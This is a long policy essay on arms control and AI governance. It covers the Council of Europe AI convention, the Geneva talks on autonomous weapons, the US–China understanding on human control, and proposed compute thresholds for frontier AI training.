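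In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) tries to explain the timing of leaders' changes of mind about arms control. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a rival state's domestic politics is unsettled, for example by a new leader or public unrest. Such events make other governments less sure of their beliefs about the rival, even if nobody can tell whether the change is for the better.

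This can lead to an agreement in two ways. Governments that had been cooperating informally start to worry that the cooperation will not last, and hedge with a written agreement that has light monitoring. Governments that had expected each other to cheat start to see some chance that they were wrong, and risk a deal with intrusive monitoring.

A made-up example shows why the second kind of deal needs inspectors. Suppose a state gains 3 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 5 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 1 but subtract 0.5 whether or not the rival cheats. If the state thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its rival will cheat, it can expect to lose from the deal with or without inspections. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, it can expect to lose 1 without inspections but gain 0.5 with them.

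Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman's earlier dissertation of the same title (2014) used data on agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that both leadership change and unrest made agreements more likely, after allowing for other causes.

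The theory fits the INF talks better than one that requires trust, because each side still had serious doubts about the other when they signed. But leaders change often and agreements are rare, so volatility can at most create an opportunity for agreement. Trump has also had a long time to form a view of Putin and Xi, and neither Russia nor China has had a change of leader that would unsettle that view.

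### Domestic opposition and the search for advantage

Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter, so if inspections were harmless, a government could adopt the level of monitoring its hawks demanded. This assumes that hawks would accept a treaty they could verify, but the test-ban debates showed that some would not, because they wanted the weapons or tests it would ban.

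Governments may also use arms control to get ahead of their rivals. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes this aim from disarmament and from stability, which means limiting the weapons that reward striking first. He argues that successful agreements have often served several of these purposes at once, and uses Nixon's ABM Treaty as his main example. In the interwar naval treaties, Britain and the United States held Japan to six tonnes of warships for every ten of their own. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by treaty. But its rival has to accept staying inferior, and Japan eventually refused. China's objection to three-way nuclear limits is also about numbers, and it has refused them before anyone has proposed an inspection system.

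Leaders may also see little harm in having no agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to convince Cold War leaders of the danger of nuclear war, and nothing comparable has happened since relations between the major powers worsened. Governments also fear that if they seem eager for a treaty, the other side will demand political concessions, for example over Ukraine. In the model, this means a small S, because leaders who expect little harm from an arms race see little to gain from avoiding one. The deadlock since New START expired fits this explanation better than it fits the trade-off, since the three governments still disagree about who should take part and have not begun the formal talks at which inspections would come up.

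## The Council of Europe AI convention: exemptions and the reach to companies

The first binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention on how the technology affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states founded in 1949 to protect human rights, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. It does not limit weapons or provide for inspectors, so the trade-off that troubled American and Soviet negotiators hardly arises. It is unclear how much of the AI industry the convention reaches.

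### What the parties promise

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties accept general principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, along with a few more specific duties. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest decisions made with it. Governments must assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses, but they don't have to ban any.

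Most of these duties require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms that existing laws may be enough and that the convention creates no new human rights. A country with strong data protection and equality laws might therefore have to change very little. The only reservation allowed is for federal states whose central government lacks power over some of the subjects covered. Any party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason, whereas the NPT allows withdrawal only over "extraordinary events".

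### Who negotiated it and who has joined

The Council's members negotiated the convention with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China, India and Russia took no part. The talks also had 68 observers from civil society and industry, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. Because states' negotiating positions are confidential, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) relies largely on seven anonymous interviews, most of them with people involved in the talks. By its account, the United States and the European Commission, the EU's executive, dominated the talks, and most governments preferred a loose treaty with many members to a strict one with few.

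Only the Council's members, the EU and the 11 other negotiating states can sign. Any other state can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it. A single party could therefore keep China out, although Hoxtell describes the convention as universally open. This means the convention is not quite a universal treaty, though its supporters hope for global reach.

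The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs four ratifications, including three by members. If the last of these came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

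No single state can block the convention from entering into force, whereas one can block the comprehensive test ban. But the entry-into-force rule doesn't require any country with a leading AI company to ratify. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova and San Marino have all signed, and those four could bring the convention into force by ratifying it.

Signing gives a government immediate good publicity, while ratifying takes parliamentary time and legal work. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which reports an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, adds that governments may worry that common expectations would gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if competitors do not accept the same duties. North Macedonia signed in May 2026. According to the news site Meta.mk, the country's justice minister particularly welcomed the flexibility the convention leaves to states,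 and a legal review has to come before ratification.

The EU could ratify first because it already had a detailed law, the AI Act. The European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian site Sud.ua. Commission officials had slowed the convention talks in 2022 while the EU was still working out the act, and they knew that complying with the act would satisfy the convention. The only party to ratify the convention had therefore already passed the law it needed, which looks like screening.

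### The scope clause

Under Article 3, the convention's main obligation covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf. If a welfare office uses AI to decide claims, or pays a contractor to do so, the whole convention applies.

For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures can count, but merely acknowledging the risks is not enough. Norway chose to apply the principles, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. Most signatories have not yet made a declaration and can wait until they ratify.

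A party can also change its declaration at any time, so a future government could switch to the looser option for companies without leaving the convention. This weakens one of the better arguments for shallow treaties, that they can hold a later government to a promise its predecessor found easy.

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out. Those activities should still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when their intended use is unrelated to national security. But no international body can overrule a government that applies this exemption too broadly.

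Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a new model is therefore mostly outside the convention until release. Once a developer releases a system, it should in principle comply, including in how it was designed. It is less clear whether the convention covers a model that a laboratory uses only internally, because the convention does not define "made available".

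The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so a treaty negotiated there was unlikely to cover armies.

### Two laboratories and an army

OpenAI is in the United States, which signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it. Hoxtell thinks ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump. Even if the United States ratified the convention, it could try to meet its duty on private companies through voluntary commitments. A study cited by Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that companies' compliance with earlier voluntary commitments to the White House averaged 53 percent. The convention would apply in full to OpenAI only when the company worked on behalf of a public body, and not if that work concerned defence or national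 security.

DeepSeek is in China, which has not joined the convention and cannot do so without an invitation. A country that is a party could still regulate what DeepSeek offers in that country. The EU does this through the AI Act, but it would have done so without the convention.

The convention exempts an army's use of AI to select targets, even if the army's country has ratified it. It also exempts a company's defence work for that army. Governments are holding separate talks on weapons that use AI in this way.

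The convention therefore mainly covers public services, courts and police forces in the countries that ratify it. These are reasonable targets for a human rights treaty, since a faulty system in a welfare office can harm thousands of people. But the convention does little about the companies training the most capable models or the governments most likely to use AI for repression.

### Reports without inspectors

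Once the convention is in force, its parties will form a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and companies. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, propose amendments and help settle disputes. It can restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of its principles.

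The conference cannot inspect a laboratory, demand documents from a company, hear complaints from individuals or fine anyone. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and an amendment to the convention takes effect only when every party accepts it. The parties' self-reporting would count as demonstrated compliance in the Uppsala ranking of arms agreements.

The convention leaves day-to-day supervision to national bodies. Each party must give at least one body the independence, powers and resources to oversee compliance, but that body may be part of a government department. The European Court of Human Rights may matter more than these bodies. Hoxtell suggests that it could use the convention to interpret existing rights in cases involving AI. People can bring such cases against any of the Council's 46 members, but not against the United States, Canada or Japan.

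### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties normally reach companies only through national law, so a state has to join the treaty, pass a law that covers the company, and enforce it. Any of these steps can fail. Many members of the mine ban treaty, for example, have not passed an adequate law. Even the international inspectors who visit chemical plants depend on national laws that oblige the owners to let them in.

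The AI convention leaves much of this process to each party. By contrast, the EU's AI Act places duties directly on companies and backs those duties with fines. If European regulators make a company change a product, the act will be the main reason.

### Security Council Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can require states to control private actors even if those states have not joined a treaty. It did so in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The network had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea with the help of private firms. The resolution requires all states to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure sensitive materials and control exports. The resolution binds India, Israel and Pakistan,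 which never joined the NPT.

The resolution bound states without requiring them to join a treaty, but they still had to pass national laws to carry it out. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010. A Security Council committee collects reports and helps to arrange assistance, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish a state. Some states took more than a decade to send their first report.

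A Security Council resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540 could bind both the United States and China, but either could veto it. They accepted Resolution 1540 because they did not want terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction, and it did not restrict their own arsenals. The resolution defines non-state actors as people or organisations acting without a state's lawful authority. The largest AI companies generally operate with their governments' approval, so an AI resolution that copied this definition would not cover them. Such a resolution might work better for a narrower aim, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

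### Would companies move?

A common objection to strict AI rules is that companies will move to countries with laxer ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that companies, unlike armies, can do this. They note that Meta withheld a model from the EU and that dozens of firms asked in 2025 for a delay to the AI Act, which they take as evidence that European rules may already be pushing firms away.

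Neither example shows a company relocating. Meta is American and was giving up some European business, and firms that lobby for a delay presumably hope to stay. The examples do show that the rules have drawbacks, and that Europeans may lose access to some products.

On the other side, Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite their finding that more verification did not widen the ratification gaps of arms agreements. The finding is weak evidence about how companies behave, and they conclude only that it should make people less certain that strict rules drive firms abroad.

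A stronger reply is that a law can apply to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based. Under the AI Act, a laboratory that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply to sell its models in Europe. Similarly, the oil tanker rules succeeded because owners who registered their ships in lax countries still had to use other countries' ports.

Market access gives the EU more influence than it would give Moldova or Iceland, because few large companies want to lose EU customers. That influence is much less useful against harm that occurs before a product goes on sale, because a company could train a dangerous model in a country with lax rules and use it there without needing EU customers.

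### What the exemptions bought

According to Hoxtell, the European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default, with an option for states to exempt them. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress had passed no general law on private uses. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, which the final text largely follows.

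The United States and the European Commission swapped roles on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security agencies. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include it, and the United States gave way.

The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain all signed the treaty, apparently because of the concession on companies, but none of them has ratified it. Industry representatives attended far fewer meetings once the July 2023 draft showed them that the treaty would require little of companies. American chemical companies, by contrast, stayed involved in the chemical weapons talks for years because they expected inspectors in their plants.

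Critics objected to both exemptions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption "blanket" and argues that the unclear rule on companies makes the law less predictable. Campaigners such as AlgorithmWatch said that private companies cause most of the risks to human rights and that leaving them out could make the treaty symbolic. "Symbolic" slightly overstates the problem, because parties still have a binding duty to address those risks, but the duty is so loose that a breach would be hard to prove.

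JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, called the text "strong and balanced". Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but flexible enough for countries with different legal systems. General principles should also become outdated more slowly than technical rules. The drafters expected governments that chose the looser option for companies to regulate them more fully over time. The parties can also add agreements on particular issues.

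This approach has precedents. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, but two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts in the production of harmful chemicals. The Council of Europe's own cybercrime convention of 2001 attracted many members outside Europe, including the United States. But states had practical reasons to join the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members, and the cybercrime convention, whose members get help from foreign police in obtaining electronic evidence. The AI convention offers a seat in a conference that does not yet exist, and states lose very little by staying out.

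## Autonomous weapons: the Geneva talks and the US–China understanding

The Council of Europe's convention exempts armies. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss one military use of AI, weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years. That same week, according to the US Treasury secretary, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. The Geneva talks include all the main military powers, but any of them can block a result. The presidents' understanding covers only their two countries and has no published text.

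### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Its sensors look for whatever fits a stored profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The operator may not know which target it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Many armed drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot picks the target by video. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, including ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

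A group of government experts agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons in September 2026. It covers lethal weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes attacks in which a person chooses the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). That exclusion matters in Ukraine, where a pilot may lock a drone onto a vehicle and let software fly the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the radio link.

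Whether armies already use autonomous weapons is disputed. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, says in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies are deploying them, for example in Ukraine. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The two sides may be using different definitions, and outsiders seldom know how much a human did in a particular attack.

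### A convention that any party can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. That rule led supporters of a landmine ban to negotiate elsewhere. The convention has 128 parties and adds protocols on particular weapons, each of which binds only the states that join it. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026.

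The parties in the Geneva talks decide by consensus, so the states a rule is aimed at can block it there. They would be free to stay out of the finished protocol, but they still have some reason to block it, because it could stigmatise their weapons, complicate joint operations with allies that had joined, and eventually support a claim that the rule had become customary law.

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to draft "elements" of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. Under these elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. States should limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They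 should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, complained that the group had restated general principles without agreeing on any prohibition. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was left out of the final text. American and Russian diplomats also removed a provision on humans verifying targets, according to a Washington Post report cited in 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*.

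### The November conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that no other state supported Russia's demand. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had reported before the conference that Russia was trying to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working.

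They also had to decide what the expert group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, and said it could deal with the remaining disagreements during the negotiations. The United States wanted five years to write a non-binding document. Nihon Jiji Shimbun compared the proposals with the result:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
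|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), or to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak. This mandate leaves open whether states will make law, which a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled. The expert group will recommend whether the document should become a binding protocol, but it must do so by consensus, so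 the same states can object again in 2028.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The report attributes the weakening of the outcome to Russia in particular. It also quotes a diplomat who attended and thought that a protocol was still possible, although the military powers had put many obstacles in its way. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because it requires the group to write a document.

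The UN General Assembly does not require consensus. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The vote shows how isolated the opponents are, but the resolution is not binding, and a government can support it without being willing to join a treaty. Many of the states that voted for the text of the nuclear weapons ban have still not joined it.

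China abstained, along with Iran, Saudi Arabia and six others. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted by Excélsior, calls calculated ambiguity. China's definition of autonomous weapons adds to the ambiguity. Its 2018 paper for the expert group limited the term to weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so a ban using that definition would allow almost any weapon that can be switched off.

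### Inside the forum or outside it

Supporters of a treaty can keep negotiating in Geneva and accept whatever the military powers will agree to, or they can write stricter rules elsewhere without those powers, as governments did in the Oslo process on cluster munitions.

The best argument for staying is that the missing states matter most. Japan's government said in 2024 that rules would be effective only if every state concerned took part, including those with advanced technology. Nihon Jiji Shimbun supports that position by citing Japan's situation. North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states left the mine ban over the same problem. A government that expects to fight an enemy with autonomous weapons would find it hard to give them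 up alone, particularly if it has fewer soldiers than the enemy.

Stop Killer Robots argues that willing states should proceed anyway, to protect civilians and to keep a few governments from weakening existing norms. France and Germany, which have large arms industries, were among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. A treaty could therefore constrain some significant producers and require them to control exports. Export controls would help keep weapons that target people away from armed groups and criminals, a danger raised by the UN human rights office. They would do less about cheap drones assembled from civilian parts.

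Negotiations could also start within the convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of parties agree. A majority is 65 states, and the campaign counts 66 that are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, though some of them might not want to force a vote against the United States. Article 8 also says that such a conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. The objectors could therefore be unable to stop negotiations from starting but still able to block the resulting protocol.

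For now, staying in the forum gets supporters less than is usually claimed. It keeps the military powers in the talks, but those powers have not accepted any binding limit, and the United States has proposed a schedule under which even a voluntary document would take until 2029. Waiting until 2028 to see what the experts recommend does little diplomatic harm. But the delay could be harmful if armies adopt the weapons widely in the meantime, since giving up a weapon is harder once soldiers depend on it.

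### Whether existing law is enough

The American case against new rules begins with the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which apply to the use of any weapon, as the United States pointed out in a 2024 submission to the UN. They already require an army to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. In its November 2026 working paper, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. For example, a guided weapon that recognises a tank may hit fewer houses than an artillery barrage. Governments could also update a voluntary document as the technology changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification.

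The United States also had an older worry that a treaty might hamper useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that complied, as Breaking Defense (2023) summarised its position. This is also a concern about screening, since the countries willing to accept strict rules may be the ones already most careful with the weapons.

The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts autonomous weapons, but it wants new rules to specify how. Its main reason, given in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, is that users probably won't know exactly who or what they are attacking. In a joint appeal with Guterres, it added that responsibility for errors and violations would become harder to establish. It wants to prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest.

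Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search 50 square kilometres for tanks for six hours. The roads are empty at launch, but three hours later the weapon finds a tank beside a stopped bus. Existing law requires the commander to weigh the likely harm to civilians, but it does not say how large an area or how long a search would make that judgement guesswork. A treaty could set limits or at least require them, but the United States would reply that one limit cannot suit both a city and the open sea.

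The United States is right that an indiscriminate attack is illegal whether or not a machine chose the target. The ICRC has the better argument on what commanders must know before they launch the weapon. The experts partly concede that argument in their elements by asking states to limit area and duration, but they let each state decide what limits are appropriate.

States also dispute the words "human control". In 2025 Australia, Britain, Germany and others wanted the experts' text to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Russia thought the phrase was subjective, and the United States said it was a new term that the laws of war do not require.

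### Voluntary declarations

The United States has offered voluntary rules for years. It proposed a code of conduct in Geneva in 2021 (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, based largely on Pentagon policy. Its ten measures cover all military AI, not only weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

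The Dutch and South Korean governments began a separate series of summits at the same Hague meeting. The United States and China both supported the first summit's general call for responsible use, but China declined to endorse the more detailed document from the 2024 Seoul summit. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not.

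The leading powers may therefore reject even a voluntary text. Governments may avoid such a commitment because they expect others to hold them to it, or because they dislike the forum or the politics of the moment. The American declaration could still influence allied armies through training and joint planning. But it required little change from the United States, which wrote it around policies it already had.

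### The Shenzhen understanding

On 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over their mandate, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

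Requiring a person to be involved in every military decision would rule out most of the weapons under discussion in Geneva. If the requirement covers only the launch of a major operation, a general who orders an offensive has met it, even if thousands of drones then choose their own targets. Neither version defines "major" or "involved".

No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. A spoken promise can bind a state, as France's promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests did, but French leaders made theirs publicly and in fairly exact terms. Bessent used a television interview to describe a private conversation. There is no text to compare with what either army does, and neither government has published a way to check compliance.

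The understanding has one advantage over any treaty that campaigners could write without the military powers: it includes two of the most important target actors. They also have some reason to keep to it, since neither president wants software to start a war he did not choose. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that narrower commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

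An agreement may also change nothing if each side would have done what it requires anyway. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, already required weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The understanding would have a greater effect if it persuaded each army that the other was not handing more decisions to machines, because each could then take more time over its own. But an unwritten promise gives neither army much evidence of what the other is doing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He warned that, without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

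At an earlier summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence"), where they could work out such details. They also agreed on a line of communication for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

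The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, and neither The Straits Times nor VOA mentions one in its account of the Shenzhen understanding. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected modest steps at most. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other.

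The incident line could help if, for example, an autonomous drone hit a foreign ship by mistake and the country operating it needed to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. It would work only if the other side answered and believed the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

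### Why human control is hard to verify

Inspectors could measure the second stage of a Soviet missile and can weigh a drum of mustard gas, but they have no comparable object to examine when checking for human control. The software on a drone with a camera, a radio and a processor can either mark a possible target on the operator's screen and wait for approval, or attack as soon as the match is close enough. The hardware is the same in both cases, and an army might switch between them with a setting or a software update. Armies have a good reason to install the processor anyway, because a drone that loses its radio link to jamming has to finish the attack alone.

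An inspector who examined the drone in peacetime would therefore learn what it could do, but not how soldiers would use it in a war. A ban on the capability would cover many weapons that armies use with a person in charge, while a ban on autonomous use would leave almost nothing to inspect beforehand. Drones are among the technologies in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where arms control is hardest.

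Evidence collected after an attack has similar limits. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot steered it all the way, locked it onto the truck before losing contact, or let the software choose the target. In 2021 UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, treated the report as a sign that such technology was coming into use. But the experts did not establish that a weapon had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the maker of the Turkish drone they named said an operator had to approve each attack.

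This would be a serious weakness for a treaty that relied on stigma and volunteer monitoring, as the mine ban does. After a drone strike, volunteers can usually identify the drone but not who or what decided to strike, so a government could deny breaking the rule and few people could prove otherwise.

Even a complete record might not show whether a person really judged an attack before approving it. In 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a program that listed suspected militants in Gaza. The army said its analysts had to check targets independently. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and a human formally approved the strikes. An inspector could count the approvals but would find it much harder to tell whether the officer had enough time and information to refuse.

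Access to the software would help, but it would also create a serious security risk, because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognised tanks could disguise its own tanks or make decoys. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the sensor data and the operator's commands, and send a treaty organisation only a short code calculated from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. If someone questioned an attack, the army could open that one record, and inspectors could use the code to confirm that nobody had altered it.

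This would let an honest army clear its name without exposing everything else, but a dishonest one could still leave some attacks unrecorded or add false approvals at the time of an attack. Inspectors would need another source, such as satellite images or wreckage, to know that an attack had taken place and should have been recorded.

Rules about equipment would be easier to check. A treaty could require every weapon to have a working radio link and a way to call off an attack, and experts could look for both in captured drones. Finding them would show that a human could have intervened, but not that anyone was watching.

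## Proposed limits on frontier AI training: who would join and what could be checked

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can count chips, but they have little to examine when a rule concerns human control of a drone. Several proposals to limit frontier AI therefore use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

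An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a more recent one. MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Its treaty would stop every state from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

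### Thresholds and chip declarations

The full text is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the training run beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring.
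- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 that had passed 10²⁵. Members could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. The treaty would require very large changes from the United States and China, but most other states would give up little because they train no such models.

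The draft also requires any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company NVIDIA, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go undeclared would be too slow for banned training.

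Each member would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and register every chip in them. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips and could destroy them only under supervision. Chip factories would have to accept monitors or stop making AI chips. Each member would also have to pass laws that bind its data-centre owners. The owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

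### A council of two

An executive council would run the treaty and decide by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A training run in the monitored range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, even if it took place in Brazil or France. The council could also amend the treaty for all members without asking the others.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also written by MIRI's researchers and published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a broader council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would decide mostly by majority, and amendments would need every member's acceptance. Two governments can act faster than 15, but Britain, India or Japan would have good reason to refuse a treaty that two rivals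 could rewrite without them.

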